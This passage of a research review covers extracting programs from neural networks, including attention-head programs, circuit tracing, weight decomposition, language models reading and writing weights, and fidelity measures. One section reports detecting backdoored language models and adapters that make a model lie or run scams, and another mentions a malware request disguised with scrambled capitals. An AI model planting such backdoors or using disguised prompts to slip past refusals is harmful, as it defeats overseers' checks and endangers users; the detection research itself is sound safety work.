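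For 96 per cent of GPT-2's heads and nearly all of TinyLlama's, the best program was one written for a different head. The programs written specifically for TinyLlama's heads had a mean overlap of only 28 per cent. This suggests that the second language model seldom found the rule a particular head follows, and that much of the success came from choosing among hundreds of common patterns.

### Running the programs inside the model

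Hayes and colleagues then replaced some heads' attention matrices in the language models with programs, starting with the heads that had the highest overlap. With a quarter of the heads replaced, perplexity rose by as little as 16 per cent on TinyStories, the same collection they had used to write the programs. On six sets of multiple-choice questions, they could replace 30 to 40 per cent of heads without a significant loss of accuracy. But they used only 200 questions from each set, too few to detect a drop of a few percentage points.

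The researchers compared the programs with two alternatives. In the first, they gave each head a program from the wrong category, such as a grammatical program for a head that attends to a fixed position. Perplexity rose by more than 1,000 per cent before they had replaced a tenth of the heads, so an arbitrary program is not an adequate replacement. In the second, they deleted the same heads. Deletion raised perplexity more than the programs did in GPT-2 and Llama-3B, but in TinyLlama the two were indistinguishable until about a quarter of the heads were affected. On the multiple-choice questions, deletion did about as well as the programs until roughly a third of TinyLlama's heads or half of GPT-2's had been replaced or deleted.

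Replacing the first quarter of heads probably does little harm because many of them attend mostly to the first token and contribute little to the model's output. Softmax makes each row of the attention matrix add up to one, so a head with nothing useful to copy must still attend somewhere, often to the first token. A program like `first_token` matches such heads very well, so they tend to be replaced early. The results for the first quarter therefore make the method look better than it is, and later heads are a fairer test.

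The programs also replace only the part of each head that determines where it attends, which corresponds to select in RASP. The original weights still determine what information the head copies and what later layers do with it. Query and key weights make up a sixth of the weights in a GPT-2 layer, so programs for a quarter of the heads replace about 4 per cent of the weights in the model's layers. Some programs also use grammatical labels from spaCy, a language-processing library that relies on its own trained models.

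### Attribution graphs leave attention unexplained

Conversely, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) replaces the feed-forward layers and keeps the attention heads. The replacement is a cross-layer transcoder, a network trained to imitate the feed-forward layers using millions of features, only a small number of which are active at once. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can add to the outputs of that layer and all later ones.

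Their largest transcoder for an 18-layer model had 10 million features, with about 88 active per token, and a reconstruction error of 11.5 per cent. When it replaced the feed-forward layers, the model's most likely next token stayed the same in half of the tests. These tests left out the easiest cases by using only tokens that the original model had predicted correctly with less than 80 per cent confidence. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from Anthropic, a transcoder with 30 million features had an error of 21.7 per cent.

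To study a prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add the errors back as unexplained inputs and fix the attention patterns at their original values. The replacement then matches the model's output exactly on that prompt, and they can draw an attribution graph showing how strongly each feature contributes to later features and to the output. In one example graph, features accounted for 80 per cent of the inputs to the important nodes. A stricter score, which fully counts only influence that passes through features all the way from the prompt to the output, was 61 per cent. Pruning usually removes about nine-tenths of the nodes and loses a further 20 per cent of the explanation. The researchers gained satisfying insight from the graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

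Fixing the attention patterns can leave the most interesting step out of the explanation. When a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later reaches "Aunt" again, the model predicts "Sally". The attribution graph connects the earlier "Sally" directly to the prediction but does not show that the model attended to it because it followed "Aunt". The D-RASP program for copying strings states this step explicitly. Hayes and colleagues' programs could also describe it, but they do not explain the feed-forward layers.

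Errors can also obscure the cause of a model's behavior. When a user disguised a request for malicious software with scrambled capital letters, Claude 3.5 Haiku refused, but Ameisen and colleagues could not trace what caused the refusal because almost all the graph's nodes for the scrambled words were errors.

Features may also be narrower than the concepts researchers care about. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with the word "during", and no single feature was active on all of them. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. Because of this problem, called feature splitting, the number of features depends partly on the size of the transcoder and is a poor guide to how complicated the model is.

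### Splitting the weights into pieces

Parameter decomposition avoids training a separate network to imitate the model's layers. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, write each weight matrix as a sum of simple pieces:

W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + u₃v₃ᵀ + …

Each piece measures how far its input points in direction v and outputs u scaled by that amount. The matrix can have more pieces than rows or columns, so features that share directions can still have separate pieces. A second network predicts which pieces the model needs at each position in a text.

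The model should give the same output whether the unneeded pieces are all removed or any combination of them is partly or fully switched on. Otherwise the method could create a separate piece for every training example and treat all the others as unneeded. There are too many combinations to check them all, so *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) checked random ones. The new method also searches for the combinations that change the output most.

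Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed a four-layer language model with 67 million weights into about 10,000 pieces, of which an average position in a text needed 205. When they allowed more pieces, the number in use stayed roughly the same, whereas transcoders kept splitting their features.

| Pieces switched on | Loss | Perplexity | Training compute at which the original had the same loss |
|---|---|---|---|
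| Original model | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All pieces | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82% |
| Needed pieces, and random amounts of the rest | 2.84 | 17.1 | 27% |
| Needed pieces only | 2.94 | 18.9 | 12% |

Perplexity is e raised to the power of the loss. Keeping only the needed pieces raises perplexity by about a quarter, to the level the original model had reached after 12 per cent of its training. The missing part therefore includes most of what the model learned in the other 88 per cent.

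Searching for damaging combinations also exposes circuits that are too small. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues found a six-piece circuit that raises this to 0.895. Four pieces carry the information that a princess is female to the word "lost", and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But when the researchers switched on the most damaging combination of other pieces they could find, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005. A 150-piece circuit kept it at 0.443 in the same kind of test.

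The six pieces are enough to produce "her", but they leave out whatever normally stops the rest of the model from producing something else. Bushnaq and colleagues suspect that much circuit research has the same problem, because most of it does not search for combinations of supposedly unneeded pieces that damage the model's predictions. Their own decomposition is only partly robust, since longer searches found combinations that completely changed the predictions.

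Their results also cast doubt on writing one program per head. In the attention layer they studied most closely, every query and key piece had weights in several heads. One pair of pieces produced much of the attention to recent tokens in several heads at once. A program for a single head may therefore describe only part of a computation.

It is unclear how well the method works on larger models. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied it to one matrix of Gemma-2-2B, a model with about two billion weights. They showed a language model four texts that activated one piece and a fifth that activated a different piece, and asked it to find the odd one out. It succeeded 20 per cent of the time, no better than guessing, compared with 62 per cent for their own method, which ties each piece to a feature of the activations. They have used their method on models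 of up to eight billion weights, but on only one matrix in each of the three models they compared.

### Sparse factors for a whole model

Sparse weight decomposition requires fewer resources. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, 2026) approximates each weight matrix as a product of two matrices that are mostly zeros, W ≈ AB, so each intermediate unit reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. The method mainly needs the trained weights and a small sample of activations, which it uses to determine where accuracy matters most. A version that uses no activations reproduces the weights more closely, but when most entries must be zero, it reproduces the model's behaviour less well because it gives rare inputs as much importance as common ones.

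Yan and colleagues replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in the smallest GPT-2, which left about a third as many nonzero weights. The loss was 3.90, and it fell to 3.44 after they trained the remaining weights further. A weight-sparse model with the same number of nonzero weights, trained from scratch on about 140 times as much text, had a loss of 3.45.

This comparison shows that the new model is as good as another sparse model, but it doesn't measure how closely the new model follows GPT-2. The further training rewarded correct next-token predictions rather than agreement with GPT-2, so it may have made the model more accurate but less faithful to GPT-2. In Qwen3.5-27B, a much larger model, Yan and colleagues replaced only one matrix.

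None of these methods for taking dense models apart produces code. An attribution graph covers one prompt, and as Bushnaq and colleagues point out, nobody can calculate the model's output from the graph alone. Sparse factors can be run on any input, but they are tables of numbers that people have to interpret. Yan and colleagues note that their factors are not unique, so a different sample of activations or a different starting point could give different units and circuits.

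### Whether language models add with one algorithm

Arithmetic is a good test of whether a language model contains short programs, because people already know short programs for it. If a model adds by carrying digits, an extractor might find a few lines of code like those MIPS recovered for binary addition. But if the model combines many partial rules, a faithful program may be long even though the task is simple.

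Ameisen and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features work out that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5. Others estimate the size of the answer, with one group of features indicating a sum of about 92. Together they lead to 95. An idealized version of this method is short:

```
def add(a, b):
    last_digit = DIGIT_TABLE[a % 10, b % 10]
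    estimate = rough_sum(a, b)
    return min(range(last_digit, 200, 10),
               key=lambda n: abs(n - estimate))
```

The last line picks the number closest to the estimate among those with the right last digit. This gives the correct answer whenever the estimate is off by less than 5.

The table of digits is necessary because a single feature can't detect every pair of numbers with a sum such as 5 without also being active for other sums. A feature is active when a contribution from the first number, p(a), plus a contribution from the second, q(b), is above 0. A feature that detected every pair adding up to 5 would be active for 1 + 4 and 2 + 3, so p(1) + q(4) and p(2) + q(3) would both be positive. Their total equals the total of p(1) + q(3) and p(2) + q(4), so at least one of these must be positive too. The feature would then also be active for 1 + 3 or 2 + 4, which add up to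 4 and 6. The model therefore needs intermediate features for particular combinations of digits before it can represent the sum.

Causal interventions partly support this account. When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the features for the final 6 in 36, the model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last place. But reversing the features for the final 9 in 59 gave 91, which the idealized program does not explain, since adding 6 to 6 would have given 92. The real mechanism is also much less tidy, with 2,931 features playing a prominent part in two-digit addition in the 18-layer model.

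Other researchers have found similar partial rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes work by Nikankin and others, who concluded in 2025 that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics". Some neurons respond when an input number or the result falls within a certain range, has a certain remainder or contains a certain pattern of digits. Others respond when the two input numbers are the same. One neuron can take part in several rules. Removing these neurons badly damages arithmetic but has much less effect on many other abilities. Models seem to use partial rules for related tasks too. *Language Models Compare Quantities Using Number-specific and Unit-specific Heuristics* (2026) reports them for comparing quantities.

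Some findings suggest that language models do arithmetic more systematically than a collection of unrelated rules would. Kantamneni and Tegmark, whose work Ameisen and colleagues discuss, found that the models represent numbers partly as positions on several circles, each tracking the remainder after division by a different number. They propose that the models add by rotating around these circles, much as Furman's small transformer did, and then combine the results. Keeping only the circles and a measure of the number's size preserved much of the models' performance. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) reports that language models solve arithmetic problems digit by digit.

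These accounts may describe the same mechanism at different levels of detail. A circle for remainders after division by 10 does the same job as the table of last digits, and Ameisen and colleagues see their features as more and less precise versions of the circle method. But they also found features that circles can't describe, such as one for numbers that begin with 95. A transcoder learns many narrow features, though, so it may make one smooth calculation look like many separate rules. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that their features may not be the simplest way to divide up the computation.

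The evidence suggests that language models add by running several partial methods in parallel, though researchers have examined only small sums and fairly small or old models. Nobody has found a language model that adds two-digit numbers by carrying, as a programmer's code would. A few lines of code may still explain how a model usually gets the right answer, but a program that predicts its mistakes would need the details of its rough estimates, which could take thousands of lines. Extractors are therefore more likely to find short programs for single steps, such as combining the last digits, than for addition as a whole.

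## Language models that read and write the weights of other networks

Hayes and colleagues had a language model write programs from records of where attention heads attend. A more direct approach is to give the language model the network's weights. On 2 November 2026, Rikiya Takehi and three colleagues at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published a blog post about GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. They reported that Astra could identify what small networks had been trained to do, repair faulty ones and write new ones, all without gradient descent, the usual training procedure. They called this weight-space programming. According to the Hindustan Times, the post soon led people to speculate about AI systems that improve their own weights.

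### Weights alone, Python and trial runs

Astra had very different kinds of access across the experiments, most of which are described by Ahmed and Goworek and colleagues. The car repair in the table comes from *Weight-space programming for tractor guidance controller* (2026), a follow-up in which language models wrote weights to steer a real tractor.

| Task | What Astra had | Result |
|---|---|---|
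| Name the game a small network plays | The weights, with labels for the inputs | Recognised four games, though it called Freeway by the name of a similar game, Frogger |
| Write a network that plays Breakout | The game's rules and code, one reply, no tools | 517 points |
| Repair a network that drives a simulated car | One reply | Fixed by changing 3.5% of the weights |
| Tell which of two language models is sycophantic | Python and the weights, then attention patterns as well | Failed at first, then succeeded |
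| Write a network that plays Go | Up to 50 runs of the network | A working network of about 1.5 million weights |
| Improve Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model | Python and 50 trials | Score on a maths test rose from 7.9% to 48.1% |

Goworek and colleagues cite Matthew Honnibal, a critic of the post, who counted only three experiments that used raw weights alone. Every experiment on a language model used Python.

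The Qwen repair, which attracted much of the attention, is the furthest from simply reading weights. Thomas, in *Une IA modifie directement Qwen*, points out that examples and feedback from the trials guided Astra, and Inc. Russia reports that the successful session took about 20 hours. Qwen had been repeating the same reasoning until it ran out of space. *Как редактирование генов для нейронных сетей* (2026) explains that Astra linked the repetition to one direction in the weights of the 15th and 19th layers and adjusted 131,072 of about 800 million weights. The share of answers that hit the length limit fell from 93 to 33 per cent.

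Before the repair, Qwen finished only 7 per cent of its answers, which mainly explains its score of 7.9 per cent. The same approach brought no significant gain in maths for Gemma 3 270M, a small model that rarely repeats itself. Goworek and colleagues also cite Curtis Pyke's finding that Qwen's gain shrinks sharply when the model picks its next tokens under different settings. Astra found and removed one fault without needing to work out how Qwen does mathematics.

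### Repeating the Breakout experiment

Goworek and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute began repeating the experiments the day after the post appeared and spent three days on them. Astra's networks for Breakout scored 514, 550 and 307. Its networks averaged 66 on Asterix, where MIT had reported 53, and 26 on Seaquest, about half of MIT's single result.

Two new versions of Breakout, one with left and right swapped and one upside down, tested whether Astra was recalling a network from its training data. The network Astra had written for the standard game scored almost nothing on either. The networks it wrote for the new versions averaged 515 on both.

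The MIT researchers compared Astra's network with one of the same shape that they trained with PPO for 500 million steps. The PPO network scored only 25. Goworek and colleagues think this baseline was poorly tuned, since other researchers report about 679 for PPO on this game, although those researchers may have calculated the score differently.

Goworek and colleagues also asked several language models for the same strategy as a Python program, to separate not knowing how to play from not being able to put a strategy into weights. These are the average scores on Breakout:

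| Model | Released | Python program | Written network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 6 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | July 2026 | 580 | 31 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July 2026 | 79 | 31 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | September 2026 | 626 | 112 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 696 | 457 |

Two of Opus 5.5's three attempts at a network count as 0 because it ran out of output before writing any weights, and the third scored 336. By July 2026 one model could write an excellent program but only a poor network. The ability to translate the strategy into weights appeared in September, but the programs still played better.

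### A network with 815 working weights

Astra's network has 600 inputs, which describe a 10-by-10 board in six layers, one for each kind of object. It has two hidden layers of 32 units and six outputs, one per action. Of its 20,486 weights, only 815 are not zero, and it uses only six of the 32 units in the first layer. Two of these track which way the ball is moving. The other four predict the column where it will land after bouncing off the walls. The second layer moves the paddle towards that column. Nothing in the network responds to the bricks. In outline, the strategy is:

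```
def move(ball, direction, paddle):
    landing = landing_column(ball, direction)
    if landing < paddle:
        return "left"
    if landing > paddle:
        return "right"
    return "stay"
```

As with compiled networks, this network's few connections make it easier to turn back into code, and so do its large weights. Suppose a unit computes tanh(1000(c − p) − 500), where c is the column where the ball lands, p is the paddle's column, and tanh squeezes its input into the range from −1 to 1. Because c and p are whole numbers, the result is practically −1 when c is at most p and practically 1 when c is larger, so the unit is equivalent to an if-statement. If the weight were 0.08 instead of 1,000 and the constant were reduced to match, the result would be 0.04 when the ball lands one column to the right of the paddle and 0.35 when it lands five columns to the right. Later units could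 use these intermediate values, so a faithful program would have to keep them.

The weights into the second layer of Astra's network are in the hundreds, up to 1,000. In a network trained with PPO, nearly every weight is nonzero, the median size is 0.08 and the largest is below 9.

Claude Opus 5.5 and Astra itself separately decompiled Astra's network. They could analyse the weights with Python but were told not to run the network. This rule was not technically enforced, but another AI agent later checked that they had complied. Opus 5.5 took about six minutes and Astra about four. Both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 test states and, like the network, averaged 502.9 points over 1,000 games. Both models' explanations also matched the design that Astra had described when it wrote the weights. That description can be used to check the explanations, much as the source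 program can for a network compiled with Tracr.

The models had the game's rules and source code, which would have made the strategy easier to guess, but they also succeeded when told nothing about the game. They worked out that the inputs formed a grid, and Opus 5.5 identified the ball and the paddle. They also decompiled bad networks, including one that scored 1 point, and reproduced their mistakes. This is good evidence that they were following the weights and not just writing a sensible Breakout program.

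Astra's programs and network agree even on boards that cannot occur in a game. Opus 5.5's own network uses weights of about 3, while Astra's uses weights in the hundreds. As a result, the units in Opus 5.5's network do not always switch fully on or off, and exact rules for it hold only on boards that can occur in a game. All the networks in these tests came from language models rather than ordinary training.

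### Handwritten digits and unpublished games

Goworek and colleagues next asked Astra for a network that recognises handwritten digits, a task that, unlike Breakout, has no short set of rules. Astra again had to answer in a single reply, and it saw no images.

| Method | Digits recognised |
|---|---|
| Network written by Astra (mean of three) | 49.6% |
| Comparison with the average image of each digit | 82.0% |
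| Network of the same shape, trained on 60,000 images | 96.7% |

Astra's first layer detected strokes, loops and ink in certain regions, and its second layer compared these with made-up versions of each digit. The networks recognised most 0s and 1s but only about a fifth of the 9s. They did far better than the 10 per cent expected from guessing, so Astra can put some information about the shapes of digits into weights. The other two methods had the advantage of using real images, but people usually train a network because they cannot write down in advance what the examples would teach it.

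Lehmann (2026), in *Compiling Known Rules into Compact Neural Agents*, tested nine language models on 20 families of unpublished puzzle games. The models could read each game's code but not the levels used for the final test. With feedback on their first attempts, the four strongest models wrote weights for a network with a fixed architecture, which solved 33 to 56 per cent of the test episodes. Networks they designed themselves solved 68 to 90 per cent, and their Python programs solved 97 to 100 per cent.

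Training the fixed network on the visible levels worked much less well than writing its weights, and the trained network solved at most 11 per cent of the episodes on new levels. The gap mostly shows the value of reading the game's code, which training could not use.

In the networks that the models designed themselves, 93 per cent of the parameters were zero, and 90 per cent of the nonzero ones were small whole numbers or powers of two. The networks contained ordinary logic, such as "not x" written as 1 − min(ReLU(x), 1) and "x and y" written as a product. Lehmann calls them "programs in network form". The rules of the study encouraged this by forbidding the models to fit weights to data or search for good ones.

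Lehmann also used causal interventions to check whether five of the best fixed networks worked as their writers described. Fourteen of the 17 predictions about the effect of disabling a named part were right. One network relied on a "flood fill", which spreads a signal through connected squares of the board, and disabling it cut the success rate from 97 per cent to 0.

Written weights are also fragile. When Lehmann added random noise one ten-millionth the size of a typical weight to 18 written versions of the fixed network, their success rate fell from 51 to 31 per cent. When Lehmann tried to improve them with PPO, their success rate had fallen to 4 per cent by the first checkpoint. At least for standard PPO, these results count against one hope for weight-space programming, that a language model could write a first version of a network and training could refine it.

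### Layouts without mechanics

Reading a trained network is harder than reading a written one. In Goworek and colleagues' replication, Astra and Opus 5.5 each named the right game in all 12 attempts, but did no better than chance once the weights were shuffled. The models were therefore using the weights, but the information they needed was easy to extract. An input that is never active during training keeps its small starting weights, so the first layer shows which squares each kind of object visited. Sean Goedecke, another critic of the MIT post, showed that a few lines of code can turn these weights into a picture in which a person can see Breakout's paddle or Pac-Man's maze.

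Goworek and colleagues trained networks on three more games to test what Astra would miss. In a version of Whac-A-Mole, it identified the game and all nine holes in every run, but wrongly described the player as collecting moles by stepping on them. The player actually had to stand still to hit them. In another game, the player is an asteroid that falls towards a spaceship while dodging its bullets. Astra described the movement almost perfectly, but it never detected that the ship was firing and misidentified the game as Frogger. In the third, a shooting game, Astra inferred in one of three runs that the "up" and "down" actions must fire shots, because the player never left the middle row.

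Ahmed's experiments with image classifiers show how much a language model can fill in from memory. In CIFAR-10's standard order, outputs 0, 1, 8 and 9 stand for vehicles and the other six for animals. Ahmed moved the vehicles to outputs 2, 4, 5 and 7. Opus 5.5 correctly grouped these four outputs from the weights, but then named them according to the standard order. Its interpretations of nine pairs of classes were all wrong, and it labelled the outputs for cars and trucks as deer and horses. In a network that classified satellite images with 99.6 per cent accuracy, it found a feature for dark green and correctly linked it to output 4, but labelled that output "frog" when it stood for trees.

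Most of Ahmed's tests were single runs, and Opus 5.5 had no tools. Following 125,000 weights through several layers in one reply may be impossible for any reader. Still, the tests show that correctly naming a famous dataset is weak evidence that a model has understood a network.

### Finding a poisoned model without knowing what it does

Safety researchers want to detect hidden behaviour from weights because they may not know which input sets it off. Goworek and colleagues tested this with pairs of language models of 190 million weights. In each pair, they had poisoned one model to write gibberish after a certain keyword. They also tested adapters, small sets of extra weights that change a model's behaviour. Astra could read the weights as text but could not run code.

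| Which one is suspect? | Right answers by Astra |
|---|---|
| Model poisoned throughout training | 10 of 10 |
| Model poisoned by further training at the end | 7 of 10 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 |
| Adapter with a hidden trigger | 13 of 32 and 17 of 32, at two levels of effort |

Guessing would be right half the time, so only the first and third results are good evidence of an ability. Astra never found a trigger or described what a poisoned model or malicious adapter did. It got its perfect score by detecting that the poisoned model had learned rare tokens that the clean model had not. These tokens were in the gibberish output, but Astra mistook them for the trigger. An attacker who chose ordinary words for the output would leave no such trace.

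In *Weight Oracles*, Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt (2026) trained a three-billion-weight version of the language model Qwen to read the weights of one-layer transformers, which have about 2,000 weights each. They first taught it to predict a transformer's output from its weights. When it had to compute a whole feed-forward block at once, its accuracy stuck at 45 per cent, which it could reach by ignoring the block's weights. When it did one multiplication by a weight matrix at a time, with ordinary code handling the steps in between, its accuracy on new transformers rose to 99 per cent. The model could learn each step but could not chain the steps together, which may also explain why Opus 5.5 did so much better at the edges of Ahmed's networks than in the middle.

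In the second part of the study, Kabra and colleagues trained a reader to answer questions about harmless oddities, such as neurons that never switch on, then tested it on transformers with backdoors, which it had never seen in training. They measured the chance that a method rates a random backdoored network as more suspicious than a random clean one, so guessing scores 0.5. The reader scored 0.93 on the simplest kind of backdoor and 0.81 on a mixture of four kinds. A hand-made statistical test did slightly better than the reader on the simplest kind in that mixture, but no better than guessing when the attacker made the backdoor fainter.

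These scores are still too low for routine screening. The reader flags 20 per cent of clean networks at the setting that catches 94 per cent of the simplest backdoors. If 10 networks in 1,000 had one of these backdoors, the reader would find about nine of them and raise nearly 200 false alarms.

### WeightBench

*WeightBench* (Marasini, Khadka and Rahimi, 2026) compares several language models on 42 tasks, using networks of 2,000 to seven billion weights. The models could analyse weights with Python, but software prevented training and limited or blocked attempts to run the networks. Each score runs from 0 to 1 and falls if an edit harms the network's other abilities. For example, a 10 per cent drop in those abilities reduces the score by a fifth.

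| Type of task | Tasks | Claude Opus 5.5 | GPT-6.1 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading a network | 10 | 0.74 | 0.93 |
| Repairing a network | 13 | 0.40 | 0.57 (9 tasks) |
| Recognising an impossible repair | 5 | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Writing a network | 6 | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Compressing a network without data | 8 | 0.21 | 0.22 |

As in the other studies, the best models read and wrote small networks well but largely failed to repair language models without damaging them. In the third row, a model has to judge whether a network has an ability that something is blocking, as in Qwen's case, or lacks the ability. The Claude models did about as well as guessing. Some scores in the table may be too low because runs flagged for possible rule-breaking count as 0 until a person reviews them. That affected 11 of Opus 5.5's 77 runs and 7 of GPT-6.1 Sol's 38.

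### Whether this is a new ability

According to the title of the MIT post, language models can "natively" read and write weights, and much of the dispute is about that word. Goworek and colleagues quote the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, who praised the work but saw it as "old school mechanistic interpretability research rather than anything spooky". Astra's methods support this view. It analysed small language models by multiplying weight matrices together to find the heads that copy earlier text. Human researchers had already published that technique, though nobody had mentioned it to Astra. Fazl Barez, an AI researcher at Oxford, told the Hindustan Times that the ability probably emerged only because Astra's training included people's earlier experiments. Andreas Maier, discussing the MIT post, likewise describes writing a network as compiling a hand-designed program.

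Goworek and colleagues know of no earlier case in which a general-purpose model wrote a working network like this from scratch. Late-2025 models could barely read weights. The newer models divide text into tokens exactly as their predecessors did, so the improvement, which nobody appears to have aimed for, probably came from further training of existing models, possibly on programming.

The two views are compatible. Even if each step is familiar, a language model can now do something its predecessors could not: design a program, convert it into thousands of correct weights in one reply, and convert such weights back into code. But the evidence counts against "natively". If Astra or Opus 5.5 understood weights as readily as text, a trained network should not be so much harder for them to read than a written one, and shuffling the order of the labels should not have misled Opus 5.5.

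A more useful experiment for decompilation would be to give the same two models Python, the same instructions and a Breakout network trained with PPO, then count how often their programs choose the same move as the network. Such a network has about 20,000 small nonzero weights, and nobody wrote down a plan for them. If a short program closely matched the network's moves, that would be much stronger evidence than the perfect match with the network that Astra wrote.

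## How fidelity trades against simplicity

Few extracted programs match a network as exactly as those that Opus 5.5 and Astra recovered from the Breakout network. Usually a longer program would match the network more closely, so whoever extracts the program has to decide how much disagreement to accept to keep it readable. That decision depends on which of the several measures of fidelity and length they use.

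### Average, worst-case and causal agreement

The usual measure of fidelity is an average. If N is the network, P is the program and D is a distribution, which gives the probability of each input, then

fidelity = probability that P(x) = N(x) when x is drawn from D.

Worst-case agreement requires P(x) = N(x) for every input x in a stated set, however rare. If the outputs are numbers, they may differ, but by no more than a chosen tolerance.

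Suppose a network reads 20 bits and returns the first one, except that it returns 0 for a single input that starts with 1. One program returns the first bit, and another also includes the exception. There are 1,048,576 possible inputs, so 10,000 random tests have only about a 1 per cent chance of including the exceptional one. Both programs will almost certainly score 100 per cent on these tests, but only the program with the exception matches the network on every input.

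Back de Luca and Fountoulakis (2026), in *Certification from Examples is Hard for Circuits and Transformers under Minimal Overparametrization*, prove that tests of this kind can require an impossible number of examples. They divide the inputs into 2ᵗ blocks by the values of t chosen input bits. For each block they construct a "deceiver", a function that is wrong somewhere in that block and right everywhere else. Each test can rule out only one deceiver, so ruling out all of them takes at least 2ᵗ tests, or about a trillion when t = 40. A deceiver needs little extra machinery. In a transformer, one more attention head and six more numbers at each position are enough.

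The theorem assumes that the tester sees only inputs and outputs and cannot rule out networks slightly larger than necessary. Its transformers also use an idealized form of attention, which divides equally among the highest-scoring positions. Someone who reads the weights may need far fewer tests. But accepting a small error rate does not solve the problem, because a 1 per cent error rate on 40-bit inputs still allows 11 billion wrong answers.

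For small networks, verification software can sometimes prove agreement with the network over a whole region of inputs. Hadad, Katz and Bassan (*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2026) used such software to find circuits in image classifiers. They compared circuits that matched the network on sample images with circuits that provably stayed within the tolerance under every small change to those images.

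| Images | Average parts, samples only | Of these circuits, share that held under all small changes | Average parts, with proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 |
| Traffic signs | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 |
| TaxiNet (aircraft taxiing) | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 |

The proof added only 2 to 26 per cent more parts, so worst-case agreement required little loss of simplicity here. However, an average search took between 3 and 50 minutes instead of less than a second. The guarantee also holds only near the chosen images.

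To test agreement under causal intervention, researchers pair a variable in the program with an internal part of the network, set both to the values they would have for some other input, and check whether the outputs still match. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) gives a small example. A network copies its input bit to two nodes, A and B, and outputs 1 if either node is 1. Explanations that use only A, only B or both all give the correct output for both possible inputs. But if the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the network outputs 1, while the explanation that uses only B still gives 0. Only the explanation that uses both nodes passes every such test, and researchers who preferred the smallest explanation would discard it.

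### Adding up the bits

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes good explanations as ones that compress observations by exploiting regularities in them. The principle of minimum description length turns this into a calculation. For a program of L bits that gets a share e of n yes-or-no outputs wrong,

total = L + n × H(e), where H(e) = −e log₂ e − (1 − e) log₂(1 − e).

The second term is approximately the number of bits needed to list which outputs to correct. The best program is the one with the smallest total. Here are three programs for the same 10,000 outputs:

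| Program length | Errors | Bits to correct them | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 bits | 500 (5%) | 2,864 | 3,064 |
| 1,000 bits | 100 (1%) | 808 | 1,808 |
| 5,000 bits | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |

All three descriptions are shorter than a plain list of the outputs, which would take up to 10,000 bits, and the one using the program with 1 per cent errors is the shortest. This ranking depends on the number of outputs, because the program's length is fixed while the corrections get longer as outputs are added. If the error rates stay the same, the 200-bit program gives the shortest description below about 3,900 outputs, and the exact program does above about 49,500. A rough program can therefore be the best summary of a small experiment but a poor description of a network that will produce millions of outputs.

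The three programs also form a Pareto frontier, since none of them is both shorter and more faithful than another. A program of 1,500 bits with 2 per cent errors would not be on the frontier, because the 1,000-bit program is shorter and makes fewer errors. The frontier shows how many extra bits it takes to remove each error. Going from 200 to 1,000 bits removes 400 errors at 2 bits each, while going from 1,000 to 5,000 bits removes the last 100 at 40 bits each. Listing those 100 errors takes only about 8 bits each, so the longer program is not worth the extra 4,000 bits.

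The choice of program depends on the selection rule. For example, the 90 per cent threshold that Huang and colleagues use for D-RASP would give the 200-bit program here. A frontier contains only the programs found so far, so a better search may move it.

### What counts as short

A program's length depends on the language it is written in. A task that needs a million leaves as a decision tree may take a few lines in a language with loops. Length also depends on the unit used to measure it. The D-RASP program for sorting is five lines long, but its table would take at least 180,000 bits at 8 bits per entry.

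The choice of library also affects a program's length. If the library contains a `sort` function, a sorting program is a single word, and someone who knows the tasks in advance can write a library that makes every program look short. It is fairer to fix the library before looking at the network and to count the library's length once across all the programs that use it.

In information theory, the length of the shortest program for a given task differs between any two general-purpose languages by at most a constant, the length of a translator from one to the other. But if the translator takes 10,000 bits, this bound is too loose to show whether a 200-bit program is really simpler than a 1,000-bit one.

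In causal tests, the map that pairs the program's variables with the network's activations also adds hidden length. Most researchers allow only linear maps. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proves that, under certain assumptions, any network passes the test for any algorithm if the map is unrestricted. The theorem assumes, among other things, that the algorithm and the network give the same outputs on the inputs considered, that different inputs produce different activations at every layer, and that for every possible output, each layer has some activations that produce it.

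Sutter and colleagues tested language models with random, untrained weights, which cannot work out that "John gave the drink to" should end with "Mary". With a flexible enough map, these models still scored 100 per cent on the causal test for an algorithm that can, so the score was due to the map rather than the model. Trained models needed simpler maps, which suggests counting the map as part of the program's length. That would at least expose an explanation whose map is more complicated than its algorithm, although Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to decide how complex a map should be allowed to be.

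### Simplified models on unfamiliar inputs

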